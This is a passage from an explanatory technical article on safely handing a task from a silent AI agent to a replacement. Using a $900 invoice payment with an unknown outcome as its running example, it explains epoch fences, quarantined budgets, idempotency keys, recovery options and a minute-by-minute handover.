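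The difference between reserved and quarantined money matters after a crash. If the ledger's program crashes while the $900 is reserved, the request certainly never left and the money can go back at once, but if it crashes while the money is in quarantine, the request may have left. If the ledger moved the money to quarantine only after sending the request, a crash in between could leave a payment with no entry to cover it. The order that Zhu and Wang chose can lock up money for a request that never left, which is inconvenient but safe.

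When the price isn't known in advance, the ledger sets aside the highest possible charge and releases the remainder when the receipt arrives. The service must be able to enforce that maximum, because if it can bill more afterwards, no ledger on the company's side can guarantee the limit.

### Getting A's unspent money back

B may need the rest of A's budget to carry on. In Zhu and Wang's protocol, the ledger can reissue it under a new epoch only when:

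- every gate that guards the budget has a fence against the old epoch
- every transfer out of A's share has ended in acceptance or cancellation
- every payment that A started counts as spent, proven not to have happened, or written off

A single unresolved payment of $900 can stop the ledger from reissuing thousands of dollars. Writing it off keeps the $900 locked for good but lets the ledger reissue the rest to B. If a receipt turns up a week later, the ledger records it but leaves the $900 locked.

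Quarantining A's $900 keeps the company within its $10,000 budget but doesn't prevent it from paying the same invoice twice, because the ledger counts identical payments as separate ones. If B pays the invoice from its own share and A's payment also goes through, the supplier gets $1,800.

Zhu and Wang tested the design with a model checker, a program that tries every possible order of events in a small model. It found no violation in the 16,592 distinct states of a model with two units of money, two agents and one change of epoch. When they changed the model so that a timeout triggered a refund, the checker found a failure within a few steps. They also ran a working version as two programs with separate databases, and killed one or the other nine times at awkward moments, such as just before and just after it saved a decision. All ten test cases kept to the rules, and a separate checking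 program caught a timeout refund that they had deliberately added.

The model is built so that every unit is in exactly one place, so its check that the ledger adds up couldn't have caught a unit in two places. Zhu and Wang rely on a written proof to rule that out. The crash tests didn't move money between agents' ledgers or contact a real payment service.

### Five ways to settle the payment

If the service says for certain that it did nothing, there is no unknown to settle. Waghmare and Sufi tested 50 such refusals, and their system moved on to another service each time and produced exactly one effect. For everything else there are five options:

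| Method | What it needs | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the service | A lookup that is accurate and final | "Not paid" may mean "not yet" |
| Send the request again with the same key | A service that still remembers the key | After the key expires, the repeat is a new payment |
| Reverse the payment | An effect that can be reversed | The reversal can have an unknown outcome too |
| Write the amount off | Nothing from the service | The supplier may still be unpaid |
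| Ask a person | Somebody with other ways to find out | It may take days |

**Asking the service** is usually the best of these. *Evidence-Guided Recovery for AI Agents with Ambiguous Tool Outcomes and Partial Execution* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that an answer can be accurate without being final. At 12:06 the service may correctly report that it has made no payment, while A's accepted request waits for a batch at five. Some services also take a while to show a payment they have already made.

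An empty lookup therefore rules out a payment only after a guaranteed time limit has passed. Suppose A's request reached the service by noon, the service completes or drops every accepted request within 10 minutes, and a completed payment shows up within another minute. An empty lookup at 12:11 then shows that A's request did not and will not produce a payment, provided that the fence has blocked any later requests. If somebody has retried the request, the wait restarts from the retry, which may have a different limit. Without a guaranteed limit, an empty lookup is inconclusive, but a lookup that finds the payment still confirms that it was made.

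Alternatively, the controller in Zhu and Wang's design can use the gate to check what happened to A's request. After installing the fence, the controller resends the original request unchanged, with the old epoch and the old key. If the gate had already accepted the request, it returns the recorded outcome. If it hadn't, it rejects the request because the epoch is out of date. Neither response causes a new payment.

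**Sending the request again under the new epoch** is different because it may cause a payment. A payment is the intended result if A's attempt failed, and the key prevents a duplicate if it succeeded. This protection requires the service to still have the key stored and to match it across the two agents. A request that B sends just before the key expires can arrive just after it expires. If the service replies "already done", the bank may still have returned the money since.

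Somebody also has to remember which service A used. Waghmare and Sufi killed their runtime at three points, restarted it with a different service as its first choice, and repeated each combination five times:

| When the runtime died | Where it kept its records | Service ignores repeats | Service performs repeats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the effect | memory or disk | one effect | one effect |
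| After the effect, before the reply | memory | two effects | two effects |
| After the effect, before the reply | disk | one effect | two effects |
| After the reply, before passing it on | memory | two effects | two effects |
| After the reply, before passing it on | disk | one effect | one effect |

A runtime that had lost its records went to the other service, which had never heard of the key. One that had kept them went back to the right service, but that was enough only if it had already received the reply or if the service ignored repeats. For a handover, this means that B needs A's key, the name of the service, and a service that honours the key. (The services were simulated, and the tests didn't include a power failure.)

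**Reversing the payment** can recover A's $900 if it was paid and let B start afresh, but it doesn't reliably prevent a duplicate. Suppose B asks for a refund at 12:06, while A's payment is still waiting for the five o'clock batch. The service finds nothing to refund, B pays, and A's payment also goes through at five. Even if B asks after A's payment has gone through, the refund can time out, and then the controller has two unknown outcomes instead of one. Zhu and Wang treat a reversal as a new effect that needs its own permission and its own place in the budget. A reversal also doesn't change the fact that a duplicate happened. Some effects can't be reversed at all; for example, deleting the record of an email doesn't remove it from the recipient's inbox.

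**Writing the amount off** settles the ledger, as above, but says nothing about whether the supplier has the money. The company still has to decide whether to pay again. If $p$ is the probability that A's payment went through, $d$ the cost of a duplicate and $w$ the cost of leaving the invoice unpaid, paying again is cheaper on average when

$$p\,d < (1-p)\,w, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad p < \frac{w}{w+d}.$$

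With a late fee of $45 and no way to recover a duplicate $900 payment, the company should pay again only if it thinks the chance that A's payment went through is below about 5%. If the supplier reliably returns overpayments and a duplicate costs only $20 in paperwork, the threshold rises to about 69%. These figures are invented, but they show why one rule won't suit every supplier. In both cases, the company knowingly accepts the risk of a duplicate, which is unavoidable under the impossibility argument if it insists on getting the job done.

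**Asking a person** works because a person can get information that the controller can't, for instance by phoning the supplier. Zhu and colleagues recommend handing over the requests already sent, the effects known to have happened, the possibilities still open, the work that remains, the actions still allowed, and the resources used so far. For the invoice, the handover could be a short note: "One request for $900, under the key 'invoice-4471', was released just before noon and got no reply. The gate now refuses A. Please find out whether the supplier has the money before anybody pays again." Zhu and colleagues don't count the handover as completing the task, which seems right, since nobody yet knows whether the supplier was paid.

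### Repeating a step that later came undone

B will often inherit several of A's steps, and it may have to repeat a step for reasons other than an unknown outcome. Li and colleagues use the example of a robot that has to open a cabinet, put an object inside and close the cabinet. If somebody pushes the door shut after the robot opens it, the robot has to open it again before going on, which they call a repair. If the robot tried to put the object inside and the sensor reading is missing, it must get a new reading or stop.

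A repair requires proof that the earlier step worked, a current observation that its result is gone, and a next step that needs that result. An expired observation isn't enough, and the agent can't justify repeating a step whose outcome is unknown by calling it a repair. In simulated household tasks, agents using the system made all three required repairs, a very small sample, and never improperly repeated an action whose evidence stayed missing.

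The repair rule covers actions that set a state, like opening a door. It doesn't permit a second payment just because the first one is no longer visible in the account.

### How well agents choose a method

Zhu and colleagues tested how well different strategies choose among these methods. They wrote 20 simulated scenarios, on subjects such as billing records, stock and files, with 37 variations of what had happened. Each strategy received a complete list of the possible variations, including how long each request might take, but not which one had occurred. A safety check blocked any action that could cause new damage in any variation not yet ruled out.

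Four active strategies each completed 28 of the 37 variations. Some variations allowed no safe completion. One strategy planned several steps ahead, one looked a single step ahead, one followed fixed rules, and one checked and waited before doing anything else. Planning several steps ahead saved four units of made-up fees but took more computation, so a company that already has sensible rules for each service would have gained very little from a planner.

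Language models did much worse when they had to choose by themselves. Two small models, gpt-oss-20b and glm-4.7-flash, each worked through 29 of the variations twice, once with only the evidence and once with the planner's suggestion for the next step as well:

| What the model received | Tasks safely completed | Actions it proposed |
|---|---|---|
| The evidence | 9 of 58 | 399 |
| The evidence and a suggested next step | 30 of 58 | 272 |

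Both conditions used the same safety check, so the difference lies in getting the work done, not in avoiding damage. Suggestions from the fixed rules might have helped just as much, since the rules had tied with the planner, but Zhu and colleagues didn't test that. Larger models may also need less help. Still, a controller that has rules for settling a payment should probably apply them itself rather than leave the choice to B.

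The list of possibilities is the least realistic part. A real controller that gets a timeout from a payment service doesn't have a complete list of what might have happened, and if its list omits the true outcome, the safety check can approve a duplicate payment.

### Work that can't wait for the handover

An invoice can usually wait ten minutes or even a day, but repairs to a company's website can't. Suppose an agent is allowed to make at most 20 changes to live servers, one of Zhu and Wang's examples of a budget, and it goes silent during an outage.

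The simplest response is to pause all changes until the controller has fenced A and settled its last change. This is safe, but the pause can last indefinitely if one of the servers doesn't respond.

B could instead start immediately on servers that A never had permission to change. A's late changes can't interfere with work on those servers, so B doesn't have to wait for a fence. But A's credentials must already exclude those servers before the trouble starts, and this approach doesn't help if the broken server is one that A could change.

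The third possibility is to divide the budget in advance, with 15 changes for A and 5 for B. When A goes silent, B can use its 5 without asking anybody, even if B can't reach the controller. The total can't exceed 20, whatever A still does.

Zhu and Wang prove that keeping all 20 changes in a common pool until an agent needs one does not work. Suppose one change is left in the pool and a network fault separates A from B. If each must be able to use the change without contacting the other, each will use it when its own request comes in, because neither can tell whether the other has had a request too, and the company will get 21 changes. Dividing the budget avoids this because only one agent ever has the right to the last change.

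The drawback is that B may run out of changes while some of A's share is unused. If A had used 6 changes and one more has an unknown outcome, B can't use the remaining 8 until the controller has closed A's epoch. Zhu and Wang suggest dividing the budget by expected demand, keeping small emergency reserves in several places, and moving shares before a planned disconnection.

Even with a divided budget, A and B could change the same server in opposite directions, because the budget limits only how many changes they make. B's emergency share should therefore be reserved for servers that A can't reach, or for actions that do no harm if both agents take them, such as switching visitors to a backup site.

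### The whole handover, minute by minute

In the invoice example, the company's gate holds the only payment credential. The payment service offers a reliable lookup and completes or drops every accepted request within 10 minutes. The gate sends A's payment at 11:59:50, the payment takes at most 5 seconds to arrive, and A's last heartbeat comes at noon.

| Time | What happens | What B may do if the handover gets stuck here |
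|---|---|---|
| 12:05:00 | After 5 minutes of silence, the controller suspects A | Start up, read the invoice, and work on tasks that A had no authority over |
| 12:05:01 | The controller retires epoch 7 in the ledger, which stops issuing authority under it | The same, because A's request can still get through the gate |
| 12:05:03 | The gate installs epoch 8 and confirms | Also look up the payment, but treat "not paid" as provisional |
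| 12:05:10 to 12:06:30 | The controller closes the carriers: it ends the helper, revokes its token, disables the nightly job and the watchdog, fences the queue, and collects every report | The same, and help to track down the missing report |
| 12:06:31 | The lookup returns "processing" | Keep asking, but not pay |
| 12:10:00 | The lookup returns "paid", and the ledger moves $900 from quarantined to spent | |
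| 12:10:01 | The controller grants B epoch 8, along with A's records | |

The gate installs epoch 8 about five minutes before the controller grants it to B, and B has no credential for that epoch until the grant. The controller can order A's host to kill A at any time after 12:05, but it doesn't have to wait for the host to reply as long as the fences work.

The watchdog needs attention early, because its ten minutes of silence began at noon and the controller has only until 12:10 to disable it.

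Suppose the queue's operator never sends its report. The verdict stays at "Indeterminate", and B doesn't get epoch 8. If every payment has to pass the gate, an old message in that queue can't pay the supplier, and the company could let B handle only the payment. The company would then be relying on the gate rather than the verdict, and would have to be sure that no program behind the queue has its own card number or password. B should still leave alone anything else that A's message might change, such as the shared supplier file.

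If the lookup had returned a final answer of "not paid" at 12:10, the $900 would have been released from quarantine, and B could have paid under epoch 8 with the key "invoice-4471". If the service is down, the $900 stays in quarantine and somebody phones the supplier. Meanwhile, the controller can give B a narrower permission for parts of the job that don't depend on the payment, like checking the tax on the invoice, but B shouldn't tell the supplier that the money is on its way.

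Even with epoch 8, B should check A's plan before following it. In *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans*, Chen, Wang and Brinton (2026) describe agents with current information that follow a plan another agent made from older information. They ran 30 workflows with five agents each and changed one requirement after planning. An agent that only refreshed its own data followed the outdated plan all 30 times. Their program, PlanFence, records the exact document versions each plan was based on and compares them with the current versions before the plan's next outside effect. If something has changed, it allows one new plan, and it blocks the action if that plan is also out of date. With PlanFence, all 30 workflows ended correctly. The check works only if programmers record the right documents, and a document can still change between the check and the action.

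Suppose the supplier sent a corrected invoice for $850 at 12:02. A's plan is to file the $900 receipt and close the case. B has the receipt, the corrected invoice and a valid epoch, and it should ask the supplier for $50 back.
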